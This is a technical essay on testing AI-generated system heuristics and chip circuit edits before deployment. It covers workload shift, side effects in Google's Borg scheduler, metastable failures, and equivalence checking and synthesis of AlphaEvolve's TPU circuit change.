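Language models make specialization much cheaper. *Vulcan* evolved a separate rule for each of 32 combinations of recording, cache size and object-size setting, and the language models cost $272 in total, or about $8.50 per rule. In one case, the evolved rule missed 35.4 percent of requests, compared with more than 72 percent for two strong existing rules. But the evolved rules beat all nine existing rules in only two of the 32 cases and ranked in the top three in 13. An operator who specializes a heuristic should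 therefore still compare it with several standard ones.

A specialized rule can also carry over to similar workloads. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that a rule evolved on one storage recording beat every existing rule on 48 percent of the recordings in the dataset. Three other rules, each evolved on a different recording, did so on 42, 31 and 14 percent. The same method produced all four rules, so the team had to test each one to learn how far it would carry over.

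Specialization is a reasonable choice if the operator notices when conditions leave the intended range. Dwivedula and colleagues distinguish explicit changes, such as replacing hard disks with solid-state drives, from implicit ones, such as users' habits changing with the time of day. The operator can start a new search before an explicit change, but has to monitor the live system to detect an implicit one. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest keeping the old heuristic in use, at reduced performance, until a better one is ready, and building a library of heuristics for different conditions. *Vulcan* leaves open when to start a new search and how to switch between heuristics.

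*Autopoiesis* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own policy for serving language models while it runs. In one experiment, a policy that kept using an outdated plan had 50 percent higher serving latency than the evolved policy, which replanned nine times in volatile conditions and twice in stable ones. Rewriting the policy could reduce the harm from distribution shift, but it leaves less time to check each new version for the problems described earlier.

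### A test plan

Engineers should first split the data by time, running the search on older recordings and testing the winner on later ones. To estimate how well a winner holds up over a longer period, they can run the search using only data from before a date one year ago, then test the winner on each month since. If its gain over the old heuristic falls from 0.7 points to 0.4 after nine months, the gain of the current search's winner may well decline similarly. This tests the search procedure, not the exact heuristic the team plans to deploy, but it does not require waiting another year.

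Leaving whole cells out of the search data tests how the heuristic performs after a different kind of change, a move to a new site. A random split doesn't test this because it puts jobs from the same cell, with the same users and machines, in both the search data and the test data. The team should report the result for each cell as well as the average.

Recorded data may still contain too little variation, so the next step is to change the mix of jobs deliberately. For a job scheduler, useful changes include:

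| Change | Problem it might reveal |
|---|---|
| More jobs that need a whole machine | Small jobs have spread across every machine |
| Requests for zero or almost zero CPU or memory | The score is undefined, or one term outweighs the rest |
| More memory per core in all jobs | Few machines match the jobs' proportions |
| A new type of machine | Too many jobs go to one type |
| A smaller cell or a short burst of jobs | The gain depends on a long supply of new jobs |

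Test workloads need to vary the features that affect the heuristic. Sim and colleagues generated hundreds of new packing problems by rearranging the order of the items, whose sizes were all between 20 and 100. On the problems where it did not produce the best result, an evolved rule called FS2 came within 1 percent of that result more often than any other rule. On the 12 independent datasets, where item sizes varied widely, FS2 ranked eighth out of ten. Despite their apparent variety, the generated problems did not test the kind of change that hurt FS2.

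The team should also replay past emergencies, such as a sudden load spike or the loss of a power supply line, and set a separate pass mark for each, such as the longest acceptable wait for a high-priority job. Poor performance in an emergency barely affects a monthly average. If a heuristic packs jobs 20 percent less efficiently for one hour of a 30-day month, the average falls by only about 0.03 percent, even though the operator may need the capacity most during that hour.

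After these tests, engineers can search for bad cases that they did not think of and that do not appear in their records. A program like the one in RAISE can hold the finished heuristic fixed and vary the workload. It should look for the largest loss relative to the old heuristic, because some workloads are hard for every heuristic and are no reason to reject the new one. Engineers could base the limits of the search on past data, such as the largest changes in job size and memory per core over the past two years, plus some margin. Once the team adds a bad case to the evaluator, that case no longer counts as a test.

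Engineers should use the results to write down the range of workloads the heuristic can be used on. They should define that range in quantities the live system can measure, because a program can't check a description as vague as "normal workloads". For FS1, the range might be items of at least 20 units, bins that hold 150 and an expected supply of well over 90 items. For a scheduling formula, it might include a minimum CPU and memory request, a limit on the share of jobs that need most of a machine, and a list of tested machine types.

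Outside that range, the scheduler needs a fallback, usually the old heuristic. For an unusual job, such as one that requests no CPU, the scheduler can use the old heuristic for that job alone, but it must score every machine that way because scores from the two formulas are not comparable. If the whole mix of jobs has changed, the entire cell should switch. A short delay before switching back keeps the scheduler from alternating between the two when conditions are near the limit.

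Engineers also have to test the switch to the old heuristic, because the old heuristic has to work with the placements the new one made. In the two-machine example, changing to best fit after the second small job does not help the large job, because both machines still have only 7 cores free. The large job must wait until a small job finishes or the scheduler moves or stops one. The limit on large jobs should therefore be low enough to trigger the fallback while some machines are still empty.

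## Finding effects on the rest of the system

A heuristic can pass every test of its own task and still change how other parts of the system perform. These interaction effects can increase the heuristic's gain, reduce it, or shift the burden to another team.

### Local gains and total gains

The earlier estimate that Google's matrix-multiplication kernel took up around 5 percent of Gemini's training time came from two published figures, a 23 percent kernel speedup and a 1 percent cut in training time. It assumes that nothing else changed:

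kernel's share of total time = total saving / saving within the kernel

If "23 percent speedup" means that the kernel takes 23 percent less time, the published 1 percent saving puts its original share of training time at 1/23, or 4.3 percent. If it means that the kernel does 23 percent more work per second, its running time fell by 18.7 percent and its share was 5.3 percent. Even eliminating the kernel's running time would have cut training time by only about 5 percent. Because the published saving is a round number, the actual saving could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which would put the share between about 2 and 8 percent.

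Changing a kernel may also affect the rest of the program. A chip often moves data for the next step while it calculates, so a faster kernel might only wait longer for the data. A kernel that uses more of the chip's fast memory could also slow the operations around it. Google DeepMind's white paper lists the memory needs of surrounding operations among the reasons block sizes are hard to choose, but the search scored candidates on the kernel's own running time.

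Engineers can check for effects on the rest of the system by measuring the kernel's share of the run time, predicting the total saving from it, and then timing a whole run. If they predict a saving of 1 percent and measure 0.6 percent, something else has probably slowed down.

For a scheduler, the local gain is the capacity it recovers, and the total gain is the extra work the system completes. The total gain is smaller if fuller machines run more slowly. Verma and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent increase in a machine's CPU usage raised the cycles its programs needed per instruction by less than 2 percent. At that rate, using an extra 0.7 percent of a fleet would slow its programs by less than 0.14 percent, so at least four-fifths of the gain would remain.

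That is an average, so some losses may be larger. CPU usage and the number of tasks on a machine explained only 5 percent of the variation in the measurements. Other factors mattered more, including which programs shared a machine.

### Shared resources

Programs on one machine also compete for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between main memory and the processor. *Limoncello* (Jain, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a long-established optimization made this competition worse at Google.

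A hardware prefetcher is a circuit that predicts which data a program will need and fetches it from main memory early. Processor designers commonly tune prefetchers on standard test programs, when memory bandwidth is plentiful. A wrong prediction does little harm under those conditions, so designers have favored prefetchers that fetch a lot. On one standard set of programs, prefetching raised bandwidth use by 30 to 40 percent.

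A machine in Google's fleet runs hundreds of services, and the effect spreads as follows:

1. Each program's prefetcher requests data, some of which the program never uses.
2. These requests join the same queue as data that other programs need immediately.
3. As the memory system fills up, each request takes longer, up to about twice as long as on a quiet machine.
4. When bandwidth is nearly exhausted, the cluster scheduler stops sending work to the machine, and its remaining processor cores sit idle.

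On two types of machine, bandwidth ran out when the processors were only 40 to 60 percent busy, below Google's target of 70 to 80 percent, so the idle cores could not be used. Google's packing formula does not account for bandwidth, so a machine with perfectly balanced free CPU and memory could still be a bad choice.

Switching the prefetchers off did not solve the problem, because average performance across the fleet fell by 5 percent. Programs failed to find the data they needed in the cache 20 percent more often, although fetching data from main memory took 15 percent less time. A search application still handled over 10 percent more requests, and a machine-learning server over 30 percent more.

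Jain and colleagues instead switched prefetchers off only on busy machines. They also added prefetch instructions to common functions that copy, compress, hash or transmit data, since software can specify exactly what those functions will need. After the rollout, applications handled about 10 percent more requests on machines with busy processors. They compared the fleet before and after the rollout, so other changes during those weeks could have affected the figure.

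Testing one program at a time or counting only cache misses would have favored the original prefetchers. To find the harm, engineers had to run many programs together at high load and measure how long each memory request took.

### Lost slack

Unused capacity can look like waste in a packing test, although some of it absorbs errors and sudden load. Borg already lets less important work, such as batch jobs, use much of this capacity. A task's owner requests a maximum amount of each resource, and most tasks use much less. Five minutes after a task starts, Borg begins lowering its estimate of the task's needs toward actual use plus a safety margin, and it makes the rest of the request available to other work. Verma and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the workload in a typical cell ran in this reclaimed capacity.

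Suppose a machine has 32 GB of memory and runs a production service that requested 20 GB. The service normally uses 10 GB, and Borg sets aside 12 GB for it, which leaves 20 GB for batch jobs. The table shows what happens under two packing rules when a burst of traffic raises the service's memory use to the full 20 GB.

| Packing rule | Batch jobs | Total before the burst | Total needed during the burst | Result |
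|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 GB | 20 GB | 30 GB | Everything keeps running |
| Tight | 20 GB | 30 GB | 40 GB | Borg must stop at least 8 GB of batch jobs |

The tight rule looks better until the burst forces Borg to stop jobs, which then return to the queue and may have to repeat their work. A CPU shortage does less damage than a memory shortage because Borg can reclaim CPU by slowing a program down, but it generally has to stop the program to reclaim memory.

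Best fit is the purest form of the tight-packing rule. It does harm when either users or Borg underestimate the resources a job needs. Verma and colleagues add that it is particularly bad for batch jobs that request very little CPU so that they are easy to place, then rely on whatever CPU other jobs on the machine leave unused.

In the 2015 design, one measure of packing quality was whether a machine had a mix of high-priority and low-priority tasks, which gives the high-priority tasks room to expand. A new packing formula that ignores priority could reduce that room, unless another part of the scheduler maintains the mix.

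Google's formula slightly favors emptier machines, so it may leave more slack on each machine than best fit would, at least until teams fill the recovered capacity with new work.

### Components tuned to each other

Engineers usually tune a component while the rest of the system stays fixed. The resulting gain can depend on the other components, so a later change to one of them can remove it.

Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ArchAgent v2* when they used AlphaEvolve to design prefetchers. Their simulated processor had three levels of cache, each with its own prefetcher. They report that an improvement at one level can completely cancel the gains at another. For example, if the first-level prefetcher starts fetching a certain pattern of data, the second-level prefetcher may no longer receive the requests it relied on to detect patterns. All three prefetchers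 also share memory bandwidth.

To keep the search manageable, the team divided it into stages:

1. They evolved the first-level prefetcher and left the other two levels unchanged.
2. They froze the best result and evolved the second level, then did the same for the third.
3. They evolved all three together on a simulated processor with one core.
4. They added simulations with several cores at the end, because these were much slower.

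On the competition's held-out test, the final evolved design was on average 3.8 percent faster than the baseline and 0.3 percent faster than BertiGO, the winning design by human engineers. On a single core with little memory bandwidth, it was 4.6 percent faster than the baseline, compared with 2.6 percent for BertiGO. With several cores, however, it was about 1.5 percent behind BertiGO.

In the third stage, the researchers had given extra weight to the low-bandwidth single-core test as a substitute for testing cores that share bandwidth. That test reproduced the bandwidth shortage but not the other ways programs affect each other. The design still did well on some multi-core workloads, including mixes of only Google programs or only AI programs.

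Borg's scoring formula and score cache could depend on each other. The scheduler saves machine scores for reuse and ignores small changes in free capacity, because recalculating every score would take too long. This suits a formula whose scores change gradually. With Google's new formula, a change of 0.1 free cores moves an ordinary job's score on a fairly empty machine by about 0.0005 points, but it moves the score by 12.5 points for the job described earlier that requests only 0.001 cores. If Borg reused the old score, it could rank machines in the wrong order for that job. Google may have changed how it saves scores since 2015. An offline test would include this effect only if it ran the production scheduler's code.

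### Feedback from users and controllers

Users change their requests in response to the service they receive. In early versions of Borg, a badly behaved task could easily slow others on the same machine. Verma and colleagues report that some users therefore requested more than they needed, so that Borg would place fewer tasks on the same machine as theirs. This left more capacity unused, and Borg could reclaim only part of it because of the safety margins. Some users asked for machines of their own. Google later improved the separation between tasks, which reduced the problem.

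A packing heuristic could restart this cycle by crowding sensitive programs together. Their owners would then submit larger requests, which would change how the heuristic ranks machines. When a job is waiting, Borg also shows the user why and suggests how to change the request so that it fits. If a new heuristic changes which jobs wait, it may therefore also change the sizes that people request, and a replay of last month's jobs can't show that effect.

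Automatic controllers respond within seconds or minutes. *Limoncello* switches prefetchers off when bandwidth use stays above 80 percent of the machine's limit, and back on when it stays below 60 percent. Switching them off typically cuts use by 11 to 16 percent, which would take it from 82 percent of the limit to around 70 percent. With a single threshold of 80 percent, the controller would then switch them back on, use would return to 82 percent, and the cycle would repeat. The lower threshold prevents this because the prefetchers stay off until use falls below 60 percent.

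Jain and colleagues chose this design mainly to avoid reacting to short bursts, but it also prevents the cycle. A scheduling heuristic could create a slower version of the same cycle. If it sends new tasks to a machine as soon as bandwidth use falls, it may push the machine back over the limit. Engineers should test the heuristic with the other controllers running, or at least with a simulation of them.

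### When an overload does not end

Most side effects reduce performance gradually, but some optimizations make a system more likely to fail and stay down. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes metastable failures, in which a temporary event overloads a system and the overload continues after the event ends.

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If a reply takes too long, the sender stops waiting and resends the request, up to twice.

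1. A fault halves the service's capacity to 50 requests a second for a few minutes.
2. Requests pile up until nearly all of them take too long.
3. Senders try again, so the service now receives up to 240 requests a second.
4. The fault ends and capacity returns to 100, but the service is still overloaded. It spends its time on requests whose senders have already given up, and they keep trying again.

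Engineers usually have to turn work away to end such a failure. In this example, the service could recover by itself, even with every request sent three times, if it normally received fewer than 33 requests a second. Between 33 and 100, it works well but is vulnerable to this kind of failure.

An optimization for normal conditions can leave a system vulnerable to overload when those conditions change. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 percent of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. The change would look like a success in every test run with a working cache.

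Recovered capacity can have a similar effect. If teams use it to raise the load in the first example from 80 to 90, normal performance may look the same, but losing more than 10 percent of capacity now overloads the service. Previously, it took a loss of more than 20 percent. The length of the fault also matters, because a short one may end before many senders give up.

Huang and colleagues studied 22 such failures at 11 organizations, mostly from public reports. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures, and about 45 percent of the triggers were either engineering errors, such as faulty updates, or unnoticed bugs. A new heuristic could therefore trigger a failure as well as make the system more vulnerable to one. The sample includes only failures of this type, so it does not show how often an optimization leads to one.

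Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding every vulnerable state is sometimes impossible and sometimes too expensive, so operators should reduce the risk instead. Brooker (2021) writes that control engineers and other specialists have long known about such problems, so operators can borrow existing methods.

Researchers are also developing better ways to predict these failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulators and emulators to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model to predict whether a system has any metastable states. Such models depend on engineers including the right feedback loops, such as repeated requests, so they could still miss a loop that the engineers don't know about.

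### How much harm can a ranking rule do?

Google's formula only ranks machines that Borg has already approved, and it doesn't send requests or control other programs, so any single placement has few ways to cause harm. But millions of valid placements can together make the system worse.

Borg only partly protects tasks that share resources. Its checks cover what a task requests, including CPU, memory and disk space. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that tasks still occasionally interfere with each other through memory bandwidth and shared caches. The scheduler limits the damage by avoiding machines with saturated bandwidth, but only after those machines have become crowded.

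The approval check gives less protection against lost slack. Borg may approve a machine because it can stop lower-priority tasks there, or because it estimates that existing tasks will use less than they requested. The ranking can therefore affect how often Borg stops tasks. Borg also tries to stop as few tasks as possible, which helps if that goal takes precedence over the packing formula.

The check doesn't show that the formula works well with components tuned for the previous one, such as saved scores. It also doesn't affect how users react, although a change worth 0.7 percent may be too small for most of them to notice.

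Borg has other safeguards against a chain of failures. Production tasks can't displace one another, which prevents most cascades in which each displaced task displaces another. Borg also limits how fast it reschedules tasks from unreachable machines. With these protections, a poor ranking rule is much more likely to cause gradual losses than an outage. This argument is weaker in a cell that is already close to its limits. It does not apply to heuristics that control retries or remove data from a cache, because those can directly increase the load on other systems.

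### A procedure for finding side effects

Engineers should first list everything that shares resources with the changed part or reacts to it. For a job scheduler, the list includes other tasks on the same machine, the scheduler's remaining rules, programs that adjust the size or number of tasks, and the people who submit jobs and plan capacity. The list should also include resources that nobody formally requests, such as memory bandwidth.

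The next step is to choose guardrail metrics, which are measurements that the change is not meant to improve but must not make much worse.

| Guardrail metric | Problem it might reveal | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Tail latency, such as the time within which 99 percent of requests finish | Competition for bandwidth, caches or disks | For each major service, at busy times |
| Evictions (tasks that Borg stops early) and out-of-memory events | Too little slack on each machine | Per task per week, by priority |
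| Failed placements and waiting time | Free capacity is in pieces too small for large jobs | By job size |
| Spare capacity | New work has used up the emergency reserve | As the largest loss of machines the cell could absorb |
| Requested resources compared with actual use | Users are asking for more than they need | For several months after the change |

The team should set a limit for each metric before the test. It should measure evictions as a rate, because a cell that runs more tasks will have more evictions even if each task is no more likely to be evicted. Each added metric also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team checks 20 independent metrics and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent.

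A guardrail can also help a team choose how large a change to make. In November 2013, Google tested smaller safety margins in one live Borg cell. It used an aggressive setting for one week and a medium setting for the next, with a week of the normal setting before and after. Out-of-memory events increased slightly under both new settings. Verma and colleagues judged that the benefits outweighed this increase, and Google deployed the medium setting in other cells.

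Many side effects appear only at high load, so the test should include the load the team expects after the recovered capacity has filled up. Engineers can then remove some machines from the simulation, put them back and check whether waiting times return to normal. To reveal a metastable failure, the simulation must include retries and restarts and run long enough afterward to show whether waiting times recover.

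Finally, the team should test the heuristic together with other planned changes. Suppose one team has a new packing rule and another plans to reduce the safety margins for memory. The figures below are invented.

| Packing rule | Safety margin | Out-of-memory events per 1,000 tasks per week |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10 |
| New | Old | 11 |
| Old | Smaller | 12 |
| New | Smaller | 20 |

Separate tests would show increases of 1 and 2 events, so the teams might expect 13 events with both changes. They would get 20, because each change uses slack that the other relies on.

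Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since five changes have 32 combinations. A team can instead compare the old and new heuristics both in the current system and with all the other planned changes in place, which takes four runs. If the new heuristic does well only in the current system, the team can add the other changes one at a time to find the conflict, then retune the affected parts together.

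## Judging a change to a chip before it is made

Engineers can restore an old scheduling heuristic if its replacement works badly, but they can't alter a chip's transistors and wires once it has been made. AlphaEvolve has also contributed a change to the design of Google's TPU chips, and engineers had to decide on it before they could test it in a finished chip.

### From code to silicon

Hardware engineers describe a circuit at register-transfer level (RTL), often in a language called Verilog. The code specifies which values the circuit stores and how it computes new ones at each tick of its clock. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, describe the main steps that turn this code into a physical design:

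1. Logic synthesis converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. The synthesis tool also simplifies the logic.
2. Floorplanning sets the position of the largest components, such as blocks of memory.
3. Placement gives every gate a location.
4. Clock tree synthesis designs the network that carries the clock signal across the chip.
5. Routing lays out the wires.

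Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area. Performance depends on whether each signal arrives before the circuit needs it. The time to spare is called slack. Negative slack means the signal is late, so the chip can't run safely at the intended speed.

An estimate made at one design step relies on guesses about the later steps. After synthesis, for example, designers know the gates but not the lengths of the wires, and long wires add delay and use power.

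If engineers find a fault before manufacture, they can correct the code and repeat these steps. If they find it afterward, they need a corrected design and a new production run, which can take months, and the chips already in data centers keep the fault. Software can sometimes avoid a faulty circuit, but this usually slows computation. Avoiding the circuit is difficult if it is in the unit that multiplies matrices, since matrix multiplication is most of what an AI chip does.

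### The TPU circuit

Google DeepMind's white paper describes using AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit without changing what the circuit does. Engineers had already optimized the circuit's Verilog code heavily. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, TPU designers confirmed that it was correct, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

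The white paper also reports that synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, independently caught the same improvement. Suppose the original code describes 1,000 gates, 20 of which handle the unnecessary bits. Comparing the two versions of the code suggests a saving of 2 percent, but if the synthesis tool removes those 20 gates anyway, both versions end up with 980. The deployed effect of the change may therefore be close to zero.

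The effect might not be exactly zero, because the rewrite could lead the tool to arrange the surrounding gates slightly differently, and a different tool might not have removed the unnecessary bits. Removing them early also makes the code simpler and the first area estimates more accurate. Synthesis tools are designed to preserve a circuit's function, so the tool's removal of the same bits is further evidence that they were unnecessary.

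The case therefore shows that AlphaEvolve can make a correct edit that chip designers accept. It is very weak evidence that the edit made the chip smaller or more efficient.

### The "counterintuitive" circuit of 2026

In Google DeepMind's May 2026 review, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. The review also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimizing the design of those chips.

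Google has not said whether this is the 2025 change. Both accounts describe a single circuit that went into a future TPU, and Dean says his example is where AlphaEvolve began optimizing the lowest levels of Google's hardware, which suggests the earlier work. But "counterintuitive" is an odd description of a simple rewrite that standard tools also found. The descriptions better fit two different circuits, although a promotional quotation is weak evidence either way.

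The saving may still be close to zero if it is the same circuit, but could be real if it is a new one that synthesis tools might not have found. Neither document gives a figure for area or power. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presents two chips, TPU 8t and TPU 8i, designed in partnership with Google DeepMind, but outsiders can't match the circuit to either one because the AlphaEvolve accounts don't identify the chip or its generation.

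### What equivalence checking can prove

A reviewer has to check separately whether a new circuit is correct and whether it is better. Engineers can often establish correctness with a mathematical proof. In formal equivalence checking, a program connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

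Such a proof is much stronger than a test on random inputs. *ARES* (2026), a system in which language models optimize RTL, compares the original and rewritten circuits on 10,000 random inputs. If a rewritten circuit takes two 16-bit numbers and gives the wrong answer for one of the 4.3 billion possible pairs, the chance that 10,000 random tests include that pair is about 1 in 430,000.

The proof holds only under its assumptions. For example, a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers, each between 0 and 15, needs five output bits because the sum can be as large as 30. If the specification limits both inputs to 7 or less, the sum is at most 14 and the fifth bit is always zero. Under that assumption, the checker will prove that a version without the fifth bit is equivalent. But if the circuit receives 9 and 8, the smaller version outputs 1 instead of 17. Without the assumption, the smaller version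 gives a wrong answer for 120 of the 256 possible input pairs.

Someone therefore has to show that the inputs stay in range. The best evidence is a proof that the circuit supplying them can't produce anything larger than 7. A sentence in a design document is weaker evidence, because another team may later change the circuit without reading the document.

This also affects how much a rewrite can save. If the code itself shows that the inputs never exceed 7, the synthesis tool may remove the fifth bit without help. If the limit appears only in a document, the tool has to keep the bit, so a rewrite that removes it saves something the tool could not. The rewrites that save the most beyond the normal design process may therefore also depend on assumptions that are harder to check. The synthesis tools' agreement suggests that AlphaEvolve's 2025 change was one of the safer ones. The white paper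 says the change had to pass "robust verification methods" but does not name them.

Equivalence checking also cannot detect faults that the new circuit shares with the old one. A standard check may reject an optimization that deliberately changes when an answer appears, for instance by splitting a long calculation over two clock ticks, even if the new timing is acceptable. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds simulation tests for such changes. If the specification is a C program, engineers need a checker that can compare C with RTL, and according to *FormalRTL* (2026), few open-source ones are still actively maintained.

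A circuit's correctness has to be checked before its size, because broken circuits are often smaller. Hou and Pan (2026), in *When Is RTL Better?*, compared 215 circuits written by language models with reference designs. Of these, 98 had fewer gates than the reference, but 72 of the 98 failed their functional tests, 9 had no clear test result, and only 17 worked. In a separate experiment, Hou and Pan deliberately broke circuits. One that gave several users turns shrank from 82 gates to 17 when they changed it to always favor the same user.

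The 215 circuits came from an older public collection, and the models wrote them from text descriptions, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often current models break a circuit when they optimize it. Lu and colleagues tested optimization directly, with four models that are now also dated. Between 61 and 75 percent of the models' rewrites were functionally correct. Of the three models with published rates, DeepSeek R1 produced the most improvements but had the lowest rate of correct results.

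### Gains that disappear in synthesis

What happened to AlphaEvolve's rewrite seems to be common. Lu and colleagues re-tested 43 pairs of circuits from *RTLRewriter* (2024), a benchmark that pairs inefficient circuits with improved versions. They used Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, and Design Compiler, a more powerful commercial one, in both a standard and a more aggressive mode. They also tested rewrites by language models, and 36 new pairs that hardware engineers wrote for RTL-OPT, the group's own benchmark.

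| Rewrites | Number | Better with Yosys | Better with Design Compiler, standard mode | Better with Design Compiler, aggressive mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RTLRewriter*, by engineers | 43 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| *RTLRewriter*, by GPT-4 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| *RTLRewriter*, by its own system | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| RTL-OPT, by engineers | 36 | 33 | 30 | 35 |

In the aggressive mode, 21 of the 43 engineer-written improvements made no difference and 8 made the circuit worse. One example shows why an improvement can make no difference. The inefficient version doubles a number by adding zero to it, multiplying the same number by one, and adding the two results. The improved version multiplies the number by two. Design Compiler turns both into circuits with 106 gates.

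The comparison is not perfectly even, because Lu and colleagues judged the Yosys results only by the number of gates, but the Design Compiler results by power, timing and area. Of the 25 rewrites by language models, 14 were better with Yosys and 6 were better in Design Compiler's aggressive mode. Another 10 in that mode improved one measure and worsened another, a trade-off that a gate count can't show.

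The RTL-OPT row shows that good rewrites can still improve a circuit after a strong tool has optimized it. In one of these pairs, the original circuit takes a 4-bit number, multiplies it by three and adds ten. The better version looks up the answer in a list of the 16 possible results, and Design Compiler uses 31 gates for it instead of 38. The figure of 35 out of 36 seems slightly high, though, because in the detailed results one multiplier is identical before and after, and in three other designs area and power moved in opposite directions.

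In *CktEvo*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with larger designs and a search modeled on AlphaEvolve. They ran the search on 11 open-source designs of roughly 600 to 12,000 lines, with a formal equivalence check on accepted edits. They scored designs by area multiplied by delay, so lower was better. They then repeated the search with Design Compiler at high effort.

| Design | Reduction with Yosys | Reduction with Design Compiler |
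|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | 37.7% | 3.0% |
| Audio circuit | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Memory controller | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| RISC processor | 7.6% | 0% |
| USB interface | 0% | 1.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 10.50% | 1.77% |

The second search could use the commercial tool's feedback but still found much less to improve. Shi and colleagues explain that the tool often reduced the original and rewritten code to the same netlist. They argue that a 1.77 percent gain is still valuable because chip designers work with very tight margins and need to run the search only once. That argument is reasonable for a chip made in large numbers if the gain remains after layout, which they did not test.

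*ARES* uses a commercial synthesis tool for this reason, but other recent work still relies on open-source tools. *RTLScout* (2026) reports Yosys gate counts on 14 *RTLRewriter* cases, and *POET* (2026) optimizes mainly for power but estimates it with Yosys and another open-source program. These results are useful for comparing search methods, but the right tool for a decision about a particular chip is the one that will be used to produce it, with the same settings.

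Researchers have also begun to search for better code and better synthesis methods together. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) does this on 16 designs. Its score weights timing at 70 percent and area and power at 15 percent each, so a candidate can score well even if it uses more power. A reviewer should look at each measure as well as the total.

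### Gains that disappear in layout

A saving that remains after synthesis can still shrink or grow during layout. Wang and colleagues studied a different task, placing the large components of a chip, and measured how well early scores predict the final result. They ran six AI-based placement methods on 20 circuits and completed the remaining steps with OpenROAD, an open-source design system. Many AI-based placement methods try to minimize the estimated length of the wires between large components, because this is quick to calculate. In the table, OpenROAD's own placement method scores 1 on every measure, and lower scores are better. Total lateness is the sum of all negative slack.

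| Method | Early wire estimate | Final wire length | Final power | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.015 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.015 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.013 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.062 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.015 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.051 | 0.978 |

Five methods beat OpenROAD by 14 to 35 percent on the early estimate, but their final layouts all used slightly more power than OpenROAD's, and only AutoDMP's had shorter wires. MaskPlace had by far the worst early estimate but the least total lateness.

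On one processor design, AutoDMP's layout used 2.5 percent less power and 2.4 percent less area than OpenROAD's, but the total lateness of its signals was more than three times as high. Wang and colleagues explain that the design system had added fewer buffers, which are extra gates that help signals arrive on time. Reporting only power and area would have made this result look like an improvement.

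A small RTL edit changes a layout much less than a new placement method does, so early estimates of its effect may be more reliable. Even the "final" figures are software estimates made after routing, not measurements of a manufactured chip.

A claimed saving in area also needs a stated clock speed, because the saving can change with it. Hou and Pan laid out two versions of a multiplier, one that finishes in a single clock tick and one that takes 16. The 16-tick version was 15 percent smaller at a relaxed clock speed, 22 percent smaller at the normal speed and 33 percent smaller at a fast one, where the single-tick version no longer met its timing target.

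Power also depends on the workload, because a wire uses most of its energy when it switches between 0 and 1. If the removed bit was always zero, removing it saves only the small current that leaks through idle gates and the energy of clocking any register that stored it. Random test inputs, such as those *ARES* uses to estimate power, may switch wires much more or less often than real AI calculations. Hou and Pan rejected one of their own power results because the circuit appeared to use less switching power when working than when idle.

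Layout programs also make some random choices. Hou and Pan repeated the layout of two designs with five random seeds each, and the area varied by 0.3 percent for one and 1.1 percent for the other. A saving of 0.5 percent in a single layout could therefore be due to chance.

Engineers can measure a finished chip's total power use, but they normally have no otherwise identical chip with the old circuit to compare it with. The saving from a small change will probably remain an estimate, so the checks before manufacture have to be thorough.

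### A checklist for accepting a circuit suggestion

1. **Run both versions through the real synthesis process.** Use the production tool, settings and clock speed. If the netlists are the same, the change saves nothing on the chip, and the only remaining reason to accept it is clearer code.
2. **Prove equivalence.** Compare the new circuit with the current one, and keep the list of assumptions with the proof. If the change alters timing between clock ticks, add simulations in which inputs arrive late and outputs have to wait.
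3. **Find a guarantee for every assumption.** Prove it from the surrounding circuits where possible. Otherwise, add an automatic check that fails in simulation when an input leaves its range, and repeat the proof whenever a neighboring circuit changes.
4. **Complete the layout several times.** Use the same set of random seeds for both versions, and accept a saving only if it is clearly larger than the variation between runs.
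5. **Estimate power on recorded workloads.** Include a busy period, an idle one and the kinds of calculation the chip is expected to run in a few years. Check that the circuit uses more switching power when busy.
6. **Report timing, power and area separately.** Reject a saving in power or area if it comes from missing the timing target.
7. **Calculate the saving for the whole chip.** If a circuit takes up 10 percent of the chip and shrinks by 4 percent, the chip shrinks by at most about 0.4 percent.
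8. **Compare the saving with the cost of a mistake.** Late in the design process, there is less time to repeat the checks, so a change worth 0.1 percent may be better left for the next chip. For a larger change, designers can sometimes include a switch that turns the new circuit off, but this means keeping the old one as well, which may use more area than the change saves.

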